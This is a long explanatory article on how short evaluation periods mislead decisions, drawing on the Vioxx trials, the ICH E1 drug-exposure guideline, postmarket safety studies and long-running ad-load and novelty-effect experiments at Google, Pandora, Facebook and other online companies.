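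In APPROVe's first 18 months, the actual counts were 22 and 20. If the relative risk was constant, a gap that small would appear in about 7% of trials, so the counts are weak evidence for a delay.

How the investigators counted events may also have hidden some early harm. They left out events that occurred more than 14 days after a patient stopped treatment, and more patients stopped rofecoxib than placebo (32% against 25%). High blood pressure was a common reason, leading 31 patients to stop rofecoxib and 8 to stop placebo. If people who reacted badly to the drug were also more likely to have heart attacks, the drug would look safer in the patients who remained. According to HealthDay's *Journal Corrects Vioxx Article to Reflect Short-Term Heart Risk*, the curves separated by about four months when a later analysis included events after that cutoff, but the early difference was not statistically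 significant.

The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), followed most participants for at least a year after treatment ended. It counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular, bleeding or unknown causes. Fifty-nine people in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group had such events, a hazard ratio of 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73) that did not change substantially over time. According to MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*, the investigators thought the data were compatible with an early increase in risk, but the numbers were too small to show when it began.

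VICTOR, a trial in patients with bowel cancer, also points to an early harm. The trial ended early when Merck withdrew the drug, so follow-up averaged only about nine and a half months, but *Rofecoxib and Cardiovascular Adverse Events in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* still reports a relative risk of 2.66 (P = 0.04). Together with the difference seen in VIGOR after one month, this makes it likely that the harm began well before 18 months. The early trials missed it mainly because it was too rare, and comparing rofecoxib with other painkillers made it harder to recognize.

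### What the ICH E1 guideline can rule out

The FDA's 1995 guideline on patient exposure, ICH E1, was in force when the agency reviewed rofecoxib. For each patient group the guideline recommends, the table gives the rule-of-three bound and the chance that a harm appearing within the treatment period would affect no one in the group.

| Patients | Upper bound after no cases | Chance of missing a harm that affects 1 in 100 | Chance of missing a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 |
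|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 in all | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 22% |
| 600 for six months | 0.5% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 300 for six months | 1% | 5% | 74% |
| 100 for a year | 3% | 37% | 90% |

These figures suit harms that almost never happen without the drug, such as a rare form of liver failure. Heart attacks also happen without the drug, so one case proves little and evaluators have to compare rates. At APPROVe's rates, 100 patients treated for a year would have about 1.5 clotting events on rofecoxib and 0.8 on placebo. A trial would need about 3,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a year. APPROVe accumulated similar exposure, 3,059 patient-years on rofecoxib and 3,327 on placebo, by following fewer people for longer.

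The guideline, published in Europe as the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), lists exceptions that could have justified a larger trial. One covers drugs with small benefits, such as relief of symptoms in less serious conditions. Another covers drugs that may add to an already significant background rate of illness or death, in which case trials may need enough patients to detect a specified increase. The prostacyclin findings gave regulators grounds to apply this second exception to rofecoxib.

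Regulators still use the 1995 numbers, but many drugs are approved with less evidence than those numbers recommend. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (2026), Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues examined 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. Among 154 drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that were not rare, 54% met the six-month recommendation and 73% met the one-year one. Public reports gave no six-month figure for 57 of these drugs, so the true six-month share may be higher.

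Of the long-term drugs for rare diseases, 1% met the six-month recommendation and 7% met the one-year one. The guideline allows smaller numbers when few people have the disease. The median rare-disease drug had 333 people in its studies, so if none of them experienced a particular harm, the upper bound on its rate is about 0.9%. Bouwman and colleagues found that the median number of people studied across all new medicines fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onward.

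### Safety problems found after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and FDA safety communications. At least one of these affected 71 drugs (32%), but only three were withdrawn.

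The median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years. This measures how long it took to discover and act on a problem, which can be much longer than the harm took to appear. A reaction that occurs on the first day of treatment may take years to recognize if it affects one patient in 20,000. Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's coverage of the study. These trials can therefore miss both late harms and rare ones.

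Drugs with accelerated approval had safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs (1.15 to 4.21). Less testing before approval may be part of the reason, but these drugs also treat serious diseases, for which doctors may accept more toxic treatments. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had safety events at less than half the rate of drugs with longer reviews, so a fast review wasn't itself a warning sign.

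*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. This is a higher share than Downing and colleagues found, but it includes ordinary additions to a label's warnings, which they left out. Six of the 52 drugs received new boxed warnings and two were withdrawn for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs with regular approval, so it cannot show how much accelerated approval contributed.

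Researchers also tend to find more problems when they search more. Among drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 92% had a later safety action, compared with 62% of the rest. A drug may therefore have no new warnings because it is safe or because nobody has studied it closely enough.

### The cost of waiting

A longer trial delays good drugs as well as bad ones. VIGOR gives an idea of what patients could lose from such a delay. According to Kirchner, in *Tips from Other Journals*, treating 41 people with rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year would prevent one important stomach event. That is about 240 events a year for every 10,000 patients, of which about 78 would be severe (a perforation, an obstruction or a major bleed).

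However, Primary Care Notebook's *VIGOR study* reports clotting rates of 1.67 per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib and 0.70 with naproxen, which imply about 97 additional clotting events a year among the same 10,000 patients. Rofecoxib therefore prevented more stomach events than the clotting events it caused, but the severe stomach events it prevented were fewer than the clotting events. The trial used a high dose and compared rofecoxib only with naproxen, so the balance for most users may have been different.

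In 1999 nobody knew whether rofecoxib caused clots. Let q be the probability that it did, and suppose the trial would take equally long whether or not the drug was already on sale. Approving it early would then prevent 78 severe stomach events a year per 10,000 patients and cause an average of 97 × q clotting events. If the two kinds of event are equally bad, waiting is better only when q exceeds 78/97, or about 80%. If a clotting event is three times as bad, the threshold falls to about 27%. Counting milder stomach events would raise both thresholds.

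This calculation favors early approval more than the actual history does, because it assumes that the decisive trial is already under way. APPROVe, which was mainly a study of polyps, began enrolling patients nine months after approval and reported its results more than five years after approval. VIGOR had enrolled and followed more than 8,000 patients in 14 months, so a large one-year trial begun at approval might have given an answer by 2001. But such a trial would have needed a placebo group, and people with painful arthritis cannot reasonably go without treatment for a year. Merck would probably have needed thousands of volunteers who did not need a painkiller, like those in APPROVe.

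## Advertising load at Google and Pandora

Websites and apps funded by advertising must choose an *ad load*, the number of ads a user gets per page or per hour. Raising it brings in more revenue the same day but loses revenue later, as users learn to ignore ads or gradually leave the service. A two-week A/B test therefore measures nearly all of the gain and only a small part of the loss.

Online companies can test a change on millions of people, so they can detect much smaller effects than Merck could with rofecoxib, but a larger test doesn't make users react sooner. Google and Pandora, a music-streaming service, both ran experiments long enough to measure users' delayed reaction to ad load. Google's results led it to halve the ad load on its mobile search pages. Pandora's experiment showed that a one-month test would have underestimated listeners' reaction by a factor of three, but even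 the corrected figure was far too small to cancel the gain in ads heard.

### Why Google couldn't just run a longer test

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe how Google studied *ads blindness*, in which users become less inclined to click on ads, and its opposite, *ads sightedness*. Ads blindness builds up with experience, unlike a novelty effect, which fades with familiarity.

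The obvious way to measure the long-term effect of ad load on users is to run an ordinary A/B test for several months, with group A seeing the current ads and group B a higher ad load. Any difference in clicks at the end has two possible causes. Group B sees different ads, some of which may be less relevant, and this affects clicks from the first day. Months of those ads may also have changed how willing group B's users are to click on any ad.

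The learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate effect, which changes with the seasons and with other updates to Google's systems. Even a small change in the immediate effect can hide the learned one. The researchers tried to adjust for these changes with statistical models but found it "basically impossible", so they redesigned the experiment.

### The post-period

Google's experiments assigned cookies, small files that identify a browser, to the two groups. The design has three stages:

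1. In the pre-period, both groups get the same ads, and the researchers check that they behave alike.
2. In the treatment period, which may last several months, group A gets the current ads and group B gets the new ad load.
3. In the post-period, both groups get the same ads again, and the researchers compare their clicks.

Suppose group B clicks on ads 9% less often than group A at the end of the treatment period. Nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the ads on the page and how much to learning. In the post-period both groups see the same ads, so if group B still clicks 2% less often, that difference must come from what its users experienced during the treatment period.

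The drawback is that researchers learn nothing about the delayed effect until the treatment ends. They presumably also have to measure it promptly, since users may start to unlearn their habits once both groups see the same ads.

### The cookie-cookie-day comparison

To track users' learning as it happened, Google added a second experiment with the new ad load. Each day, it applied the new load to a fresh random set of cookies from a large pool that otherwise got the current ads. Any one cookie was almost never picked, so its user's habits came from seeing the current ads.

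On a given day, there are then three groups to compare:

| Group | Ads today | Ads on earlier days |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Current | Current |
| Cookie-day (new draw each day) | New | Almost always current |
| Cookie (same users throughout) | New | New |

The cookie and cookie-day groups get the same treatment today, so any difference between them is the learned effect of their different histories. Comparing the cookie-day group with the control group gives the immediate effect. A seasonal change affects both groups on the new ad load, so it largely drops out of the comparison between them.

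Both designs rely on cookies that survive for months, and people who never clear their cookies may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that the learning they measured depended on ad quality, a pattern that cookie bias alone would not be expected to produce. They also report that larger changes in treatment had correspondingly larger effects.

### How long learning takes

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked clicking habits under ten changes to ad load and ad ranking. In each case, habits moved quickly at first and then leveled off. Exponential curves fitted all ten reasonably well, with a learning rate that was the same for every change. Such a curve can be written as

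learned effect after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

where L is the eventual effect, which differs between changes, and k is the shared learning rate.

Suppose half of the eventual effect appears within 60 days. Users would show about 15% of it by the end of a two-week test and 65% after 90 days. The average over the two weeks, which a company would normally report, would be only 8%.

If researchers know the learning rate, they can estimate L before users finish adjusting. In this example, they would multiply the 90-day effect by about 1.5. At two weeks, they would have to multiply by 6.7, which would increase any random error in the measurement by the same factor. Google's long-term studies usually treated users for about three months.

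Three months is still a long time to wait for every change, so Google also built a model to predict the eventual effect from early measurements. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that users' later clicking habits depended on the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked, including the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. Google could therefore use early measurements of ad quality instead of waiting to measure those habits.

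This is a surrogate endpoint, but Google checked it against long-term results. Each check took a whole study, so the researchers had only a few, and several tested similar changes. The model worked for a fairly large class of changes to the ads system but did not cover changes to the page's design, which proved much harder to predict. Prentice pointed out that medical surrogates have the same limitation.

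### What Google changed

In 2011 Google changed the formula that decides which search ads appear and in what order, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figures. They conclude that the idea that "more ads equals more money" might find support in short-term tests but is wrong in the long run.

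Search Engine Land's *The Early Impact Of Google Adding More Ads To Mobile SERPs* reported that Google had begun showing a third text ad on some phone searches and may also have been showing ads on a larger share of phone searches, so the cut wasn't a permanent limit on mobile ads. The best ad load probably changes as the ads themselves change.

In a search-engine experiment by Sahni and Zhang, cited in the Pandora paper, people used the service more when its ads were more prominent, perhaps because the ads contained useful information. This fits Google's finding that users' reaction to ads depends on the ads' quality, and so a result for one search engine may not apply to another.

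### Pandora's 21-month experiment

Pandora's free service interrupts music with audio ads. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analyzed an experiment with almost 35 million listeners that ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to three, four or six interruptions per hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per interruption. Each of the nine combinations had about 1.8 million listeners, and another 18 million formed a control group that kept the existing schedule, an average of 1.5 ads four times an hour. Listeners stayed in the same group throughout, and Pandora randomly assigned new users to groups as they signed up.

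Listeners heard fewer ads than the schedule allowed, partly because Pandora could not always find an advertiser for a slot and partly because the experiment changed ads only in the mobile app. The table gives the average number of ads per hour, followed by listening hours in the final month, scaled so that the control group's average is 100.

| Interruptions per hour | 1 ad each | 1.5 ads each | 2 ads each |
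|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.74 ads; 101.8 | 3.18 ads; 100.7 | 3.74 ads; 99.8 |
| 4 | 3.08 ads; 101.1 | 3.63 ads; 99.8 | 4.25 ads; 98.2 |
| 6 | 3.62 ads; 99.9 | 4.29 ads; 98.6 | 5.02 ads; 97.1 |

The group with the most ads listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened for 1.8% more. How Pandora grouped the ads made little difference. Three breaks of two ads and six breaks of one ad produced similar ad loads and almost the same listening hours. Overall, each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%.

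To see how the reaction developed, Goli and colleagues repeated the analysis for each month as if the experiment had ended then. They expressed the result as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in listening hours for a 1% increase in ads per hour. It went from about −0.02 to −0.07 and stabilized only after 12 to 15 months, so a six-month test would have ended too early.

Pandora phased in the new schedules over six weeks to avoid jarring its listeners, so the first month's elasticity reflects their reaction to smaller changes. The calculation accounts for this by using the number of ads listeners actually received.

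### Why the loss was hard to notice

Extra ads reduced listening mostly by leading people to listen on fewer days or not at all. Goli and colleagues attribute about 18% of the lost hours to less listening per active day, 42% to people listening on fewer days, and 40% to people who did not listen at all in the final month. They suggest that session length often depends on something external, such as the length of a commute. Ads may more easily affect whether someone opens the app the next day, but that habit takes time to weaken.

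An evaluator who tracked only the length of listening sessions would therefore have missed most of the loss, even after 21 months. Adding the number of sessions per active user would help but would still leave out everyone who had quit. Pandora's main measure, total hours per person assigned to a group, includes them as zeros.

The loss was also small compared with ordinary variation between listeners. Suppose Pandora had run a one-month test with 100,000 people on the highest ad load and 100,000 on the existing one. An elasticity of −0.02 implies a loss of about 0.8% of listening hours. If hours varied as much as they did in the final month of the real experiment, the margin of error would be nearly ±3 percentage points, too wide to show a loss clearly. The same test would measure the 38% increase in ads per hour to within a point or so.

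Goli and colleagues tested whether years of ordinary usage records could have replaced the experiment, which found that each extra ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1%. They used records from the 18 million control listeners, whose ad loads differed for reasons such as advertisers' demand. A simple comparison of these listeners gave an estimate of 3.5%. Adjusting for age, location and past behavior raised the estimate to 6.3%, and a method designed to remove hidden biases raised it to 11.5%.

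One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often a person hears the same ad. Heavy listeners use up the ads available to them and then hear fewer per hour, so fewer ads appear to cause more listening. Long-term records cover late effects, but without random assignment they can give a less accurate estimate than a short experiment.

### When a wrong estimate leads to a wrong decision

Pandora's one-month estimate would have been wrong by a factor of three. But suppose the company's question was whether a higher ad load would increase the total number of ads heard. With 1% more ads per hour and an elasticity of −0.07, the total changes by a factor of

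1.01 × (1 − 0.0007) ≈ 1.0093

That is an increase of about 0.93%. With the one-month elasticity of −0.02, the increase would be 0.98%. The total would fall only if the elasticity were below −1, about 14 times the long-run figure. Even the most exaggerated estimate from the usage records implies an elasticity of about −0.4.

The results for the experiment's extreme groups are similar. Multiplying average ads per hour by final-month hours suggests that the group with the highest ad load heard about 34% more ads than the control group, and the group with the lowest heard about 23% fewer. These figures are rough because the hours include some ad-free listening by subscribers.

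Pandora wouldn't necessarily make more profit if listeners heard more ads. If it raised the ad load for everyone, it would have many more slots to sell, and the price per ad might fall. A test on 1% of listeners can't measure that effect, however long it runs. The ad load also affected subscriptions to the ad-free version, which cost $4.99 a month. Each additional ad per hour increased the share of listeners who subscribed by about 0.14 percentage points but reduced the share who listened at all in the final month by 0.34 points. The researchers' agreement with Pandora prevented them from publishing a full cost-benefit analysis, so the best ad load for the company remains unknown.

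A more general calculation shows when the bias matters. Let g be the immediate percentage gain from a change, l the eventual percentage loss from users' reactions, and f the fraction of that loss that appears in the test. For small changes, the test gives a net gain of g − f × l, while the true net gain is g − l. The test supports a change that does harm only if

f × l < g < l

For a 1% increase in Pandora's ad load, the gain g is 1 and the loss l is 0.07. Because the gain is so much larger, the company would make the same choice even if f were zero.

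Google was probably closer to the boundary. Advertisers generally pay for search ads by the click, and an extra ad is likely to be less relevant than those already on the page, so it may add little revenue. But ads blindness can reduce clicks on every ad, including the good ones.

Suppose a higher ad load raises Google's revenue by 2% immediately but eventually makes users click 3% less. With the 60-day learning curve from the earlier example, a two-week test would show a gain of about 1.8%. At 90 days, the gain would be almost zero. The company would have to extend the curve to discover that it was heading for a loss of 1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a company can draw the wrong conclusion even from a long study if it treats the last reading as final.

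### Pandora's second experiment

Pandora began another experiment in mid-2016, which ran for about 18 months and included over seven million listeners. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2023) report in *Personalized Versioning* that it tested six schedules against a control group, with heavier ad loads than before. The heaviest schedule averaged 6.7 ads per hour, compared with 4.2 for the control group. Pandora assigned only 0.3% of its listeners to that schedule, partly because it expected to lose some of them.

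As in the first experiment, listening took more than a year to stabilize. By the end, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening on the free service by 1.8% and total listening by 1%. (The paper's text describes these as effects of a 1% increase in ad load, but its graph and the results for each group match the effect of one additional ad per hour.) Since one ad was about 24% of the control group's load, the elasticity for the free service was roughly −0.08. This elasticity is better suited to calculating ads heard than the one for total listening. It implies that 1% more ads per hour leads to about 0.92% more ads heard, almost the same as in the first experiment.

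The second study also measured advertising revenue directly. In the group with the heaviest ad schedule, the increase in revenue stayed fairly stable while listening continued to fall. A company that looked only at revenue after a few months would have predicted revenue a year later well but misjudged how many hours of listening it would lose.

Subscriptions responded much faster, stabilizing within six months. The time needed to evaluate a change can therefore differ between its outcomes, and it also depends on the decision being made. The researchers wanted to give more ads to listeners who were likely to subscribe in response and fewer to those who were likely to leave, so they needed to rank listeners by how strongly they would react. The ranking from December 2016 still held a year later, although the size of the effects could vary, and they concluded that a six-month experiment would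 be enough for this purpose. In their simulations, reallocating the same number of ads raised subscription profits by 7% and reduced listeners' welfare by an average of 2%.

### Hiding ads on Facebook

A much shorter experiment on Facebook found a similar sensitivity to ads. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American users who installed a browser extension. After a six-week baseline, the extension hid nearly all ads from one group. The main evaluation window was another six weeks, but the treatment lasted about 19 weeks.

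Hiding ads reduced the ad load by 82% and increased active time on Facebook by about 6%, an elasticity of −0.07. The increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was in two alternative analyses that reduced the influence of extreme users, one of which gave an elasticity of −0.16. The effects stayed stable over the 19 weeks, and the researchers cite a nine-year Facebook experiment that found an elasticity of similar size, 0.094.

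Six weeks seemed to be enough on Facebook when Pandora needed a year, perhaps partly because users notice the disappearance of nearly all ads sooner than a change of one or two ads an hour. The Facebook experiment also could not measure some slow reactions. It recruited people who were already using Facebook, so it provides little evidence about whether a lower ad load would bring back people who had left or attract new ones. With about 400 people in each group, it could also have been too small to detect a modest change between week 6 and week 19.

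Another treatment in the same experiment did have a delayed effect. For this group, the extension kept the number of ads the same but replaced many of them with ads Facebook had chosen for other people. Clicks on ads fell during the first six weeks, but time on Facebook did not change significantly. Over the full 19 weeks, active time was 13% lower than in a comparison group that kept its own ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that users gradually revised their opinion of the platform as they kept seeing irrelevant ads.

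The six-week result could have misled a regulator more easily than Facebook. Clicks fell early, so Facebook would have had a reason to keep targeted ads either way. A regulator considering limits on targeting might have concluded after six weeks that users didn't mind irrelevant ads. The later drop in use is evidence against that, though it doesn't prove that users were worse off. At six weeks, neither treatment had significantly changed how much people wanted to be paid to give up Facebook for a month, and the researchers did not repeat the question at week 19.

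## Novelty effects and long-term holdouts in online tests

Pandora's listeners reacted more strongly to extra ads as the months went by, but reactions can also fade. A *novelty effect* is a change in behavior that occurs because something is new and fades as people get used to it. With a *primacy effect*, the benefit grows over time, because users need practice with a change or a recommendation system needs time to learn about them. A short test overstates the value of a change with a novelty effect and understates the value of one with a primacy effect.

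In one test, Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its MSN homepage with one that opened the Mail app. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, report that clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the difference in button clicks shrank rapidly from day to day. They believe that users clicked out of habit, expecting Outlook.com, and stopped once they learned that the button had changed. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying people. Clicks were a poor measure even on the first day, since many probably reflected confusion.

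*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* describes a test on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. WeChat put shortcuts to recently used mini-programs (small apps that run inside WeChat) in the search box of about 670,000 users and compared them with a similar number who had no shortcuts. The effect on how many days a week people searched rose sharply for two weeks, then roughly leveled off. A forecast based on the average effect in those two weeks was too low by about 0.48 over the next five weeks, on a scale where the effect in week seven was 1.28.

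### Why a falling effect doesn't prove novelty

An effect can seem to rise or fall because the first few days of data are noisy. Kohavi et al. (2012) show a graph from an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version, so the true effect is zero. The estimated effect still starts out negative and improves steadily for four days. If a change has no effect, its first-day result has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for the full 21 days. As more users arrive, the estimate drifts back toward zero. Kohavi et al. conclude that most suspected novelty and primacy effects at Microsoft were statistical artifacts.

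A real decline can also have causes other than familiarity. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, describe one that puzzled analysts at LinkedIn. The company's tests start counting a user's activity when they first encounter a feature, and keep counting it on days when the feature doesn't appear. Suppose each user sees a prompt on a random 20% of days, and it doubles the invitations they send on those days but has no effect on other days. On the first day of the test, everyone in the analysis has just seen the prompt, so the measured effect is 100%. By the paper's formula, the cumulative effect drops to about 25% after a week and settles at 20%, even though nobody has grown tired of the prompt.

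Chen and colleagues also found that the results of a test launched on a weekend can resemble a novelty effect if users react differently on weekdays. Grouping users by how many days they have spent in the test is also a problem, because those with the most days tend to be the most loyal and may react differently from everyone else.

At Airbnb, the trend came from when guests booked, not from a change in their habits. Le and Deng (2023), in *The Price is Right*, give the example of a pricing method that starts at $150 a night and drops to $100 as the date approaches, compared with a flat price of $100. Early on, three nights have sold at the flat price and one under the new method, so the new method's revenue is 50% lower. By the date of the stay, three more nights have sold under the new method and one more at the flat price, so the new method's revenue is 12.5% higher, at $450 compared with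 $400. The early result was wrong because the test ended before guests had finished booking.

To test for learning in an ordinary A/B test, Sadeghi and colleagues compare how much each group has changed since the start:

learned effect by day t = (Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁)

Here T and C are the averages for the new and old versions. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a holiday, cancels out. But if the new version works better on weekends, the estimate of learning wrongly includes that effect. Google's user-learning designs mostly avoid this problem by comparing people who get the same version on the same day, but they require more groups and a more complicated experiment.

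### Facebook's notification experiment

In one Facebook experiment, some users received only the few notifications most relevant to them. Visits fell at first. Meta's analysts suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept the experiment running for a year. According to their account, quoted in exde601e's *Analytics at Meta* (2023), the loss gradually turned into a gain.

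A notification can bring a user back within minutes, but annoyance builds up slowly. Chen and colleagues list notifications among the features most prone to novelty effects, because users respond at first and later learn to ignore or disable them. A short test would therefore have rejected the version with fewer notifications, which did better after a year, and a short test of sending more might have approved the worse version.

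The blog reports no effect sizes, so the size of the final gain is unclear. Reversals like this also appear to be rare. Kohavi et al. could not find a Microsoft experiment in which novelty or primacy turned a statistically significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction. They advise against extending a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. Following that advice could have ended Facebook's experiment before the recovery. The advice is probably sound for most features, but Facebook had a specific reason to expect use to recover.

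Sending fewer notifications doesn't always reduce engagement at first. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram substantially reduced its notifications with no decline in engagement by concentrating on those that changed users' activity instead of those users were most likely to click.

### Long-term holdouts and the sum of the winners

A *long-term holdout* is a randomly chosen group that a company keeps on the old version for months or years, while everyone else gets each new feature that wins its test. The difference between the two groups measures the combined effect of all the launches, including effects that appear late. It doesn't isolate the effect of any one launch, but a company can do that with a reverse experiment, which removes one feature for some users after launch. Microsoft uses both methods to check its test results.

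The gains measured in separate winning tests usually add up to more than a holdout shows, partly because of the optimizer's curse. Suppose a company tests 100 changes, each of which truly raises use by 0.2%, and each test has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If the company launches only the changes with a statistically significant gain, it will launch about 17. Their measured gains will average about 0.5%, because a change passes the threshold only when chance inflates its result. Those gains add up to 8.5%, but the holdout would show about 3.4%.

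These numbers are plausible for a large website. *Power Analysis Is Essential* (Kohavi et al., 2026) puts typical gains at under 1%. Repeating a test on new data can show that an apparent gain was due to chance. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a Bing test in which an important measure of user satisfaction improved with a P value of 0.029. Microsoft repeated the test with twice as many users and found no significant change.

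Novelty effects widen the gap between the tests and the holdout. In another Microsoft test, the Edge browser showed some users a one-time prompt to add a favorite site to the new-tab page. Clicks on favorite sites rose by 2.07% over four weeks, but Dmitriev and colleagues found that the gain came from the visit in which the prompt appeared, with no significant difference on later visits.

Two features can also draw the same clicks, so their combined gain may be small even if each does well when tested alone. A 2% gain among people who encounter a feature is only a 0.2% gain overall if those people account for a tenth of all activity.

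### What goes wrong in long experiments

Running a test for longer creates its own errors. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that these errors may account for more of a long-term result than the change being tested. One problem they discuss is that when a user deletes their cookie, the experiment treats them as a new person and may put them in the other group.

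Suppose 40% of users lose their cookies and are randomly reassigned during a test with two equal groups. Half of them, or 20% of all users, switch groups. If their earlier experience still shapes their behavior, a fifth of each group now has the other group's habits, and the measured difference due to habit falls by 40%. Tracking only the cookies that survive avoids this mixing, but Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* points out that people who keep their cookies become less representative of all users over time.

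A harmful change can look good if it drives away more light users than heavy ones. Suppose half of 100 users search 5 times a week and half search 15 times, for an average of 10. A change drives away 20 of the light users and makes everyone else search 5% less. The remaining users average 10.7 searches, an apparent gain of 7%, but total searches have fallen by 14.5%. Pandora avoided this error by counting people who had left as zeros.

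A good change can also unbalance the groups. LinkedIn improved its recommendations of people to connect with so much that users returned more often. Analysts who counted only users active in the later part of the test found too many of them in the group with the new version. Chen and colleagues recommend counting everyone from the start or reassigning users to groups.

Contact between the groups is harder to correct. Sadeghi and colleagues note that people influence each other on social networks, and that one person may appear in both groups by using two browsers or devices. If a feature leads its users to send more messages, for example, their friends in the comparison group may also become more active, which would make the measured benefit too small. A longer test gives this influence more time to spread.

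A longer test does not always give a more precise answer. Kohavi et al. (2012) found that the margin of error for the percentage change in visits per user stayed about the same over 31 days. New users kept joining, but differences between users also grew, which canceled out the benefit of the larger sample.

### Nine years of Facebook without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a holdout of 0.5% of its users, chosen at random, who see no ads and don't know they are in an experiment. The holdout is a good test of whether a very long evaluation window reveals large hidden harms. In 2022, for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited 53,166 users in 13 countries, including 13,449 from the holdout. They offered people real money to give up Facebook for a month, to measure how much they valued it.

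Users without ads wanted $31.95 and users with ads wanted $31.04. The difference of about $0.90 was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads ran from a $3.06 loss to a $1.25 gain. Ads could therefore have reduced Facebook's value to users by almost 10% without the study detecting it, but a much larger loss is unlikely.

Users who saw ads did spend 9.4% less time on Facebook. That is not far from the rough estimate of 6% in the browser-extension experiment, so nine years of ads don't seem to have produced a much larger reaction.

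Like that experiment, the nine-year study recruited only current users, so it could have missed the harm to people who had left because of the ads. However, Collis and colleagues take the fact that the two groups had been on Facebook for similar lengths of time as evidence that departures were not a serious problem. The comparison also can't measure harm that reaches both groups. Almost all the friends of someone in the holdout see ads, and if ads make those friends post less, the person without ads has less to read too.

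### Predicting long-term effects from short tests

Few companies can wait years for a result, so researchers try to predict long-term effects from early measurements. Athey and colleagues developed the *surrogate index*, which combines several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Analysts use old records to find how those measures relate to that outcome. They then run a short experiment, predict the outcome for both groups, and take the difference as their estimate of the long-term effect.

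For example, suppose old records show that

weekly visits a year later = 1 + 0.6 × visits now + 0.2 × successful searches now

In a two-week test, users of the old version make 5 visits and 10 successful searches a week, which predicts 1 + (0.6 × 5) + (0.2 × 10) = 6 weekly visits a year later. Users of the new version make 5.5 visits but only 9 successful searches, which predicts 1 + (0.6 × 5.5) + (0.2 × 9) = 6.1. The new version raises visits by 10% during the test, but the predicted gain a year later is under 2%.

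Combining measures can help when one of them is misleading. Kohavi et al. (2012) describe a bug that made Bing return very poor results. Searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. A combined measure that included successful searches might have revealed the problem.

The method assumes, as Prentice's criterion does, that the change affects the long-term outcome only through the measures in the formula. It also assumes that the relationship in the old records holds for the people in the test. Le and Deng rejected the surrogate index for Airbnb's pricing tests because prices interact with the market in too many ways for early measures to capture the whole effect.

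Product features pose a further difficulty because they keep acting on users, whereas a job-training program ends and its effects play out afterward. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024) argue in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* that the surrogate assumption can hold only for short-term treatments.

The *longitudinal surrogate framework*, introduced in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, addresses this by learning how each group changes from one period to the next and repeating the calculation. Suppose users of the old version make a steady 5 visits a week. For users of the new version, the test shows that

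visits next week = 3 + 0.5 × visits this week

They start at 5 visits a week, make 5.5 in the first week, 5.75 in the second and 5.875 in the third, and eventually approach 6. The long-term gain is 1 visit a week, but the average gain over the first two weeks is only 0.625.

This calculation requires that the current measures capture everything about past treatment that affects future behavior, and that the rule linking one week to the next stay the same. If users tire of a feature in week eight for reasons that don't show up in the earlier data, the forecast will miss it.

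The researchers checked the framework against two long WeChat experiments. One was the seven-week test of shortcuts. The other showed hot topics in the search box and ran for 20 weeks with about 3.6 million users. The hot topics feature's effect fluctuated without a clear decline for seven weeks, then fell steadily after week eight, and WeChat did not launch it. The table compares the framework's forecasts with forecasts that assume the average effect so far will continue. Mean squared error combines bias with random error, and lower is better for both measures.

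| Experiment | Weeks used | Bias: framework | Bias: early average | Squared error: framework | Squared error: early average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 2 | 0.087 | 0.479 | 0.327 | 0.342 |
| Shortcuts | 3 | 0.199 | 0.401 | 0.324 | 0.263 |
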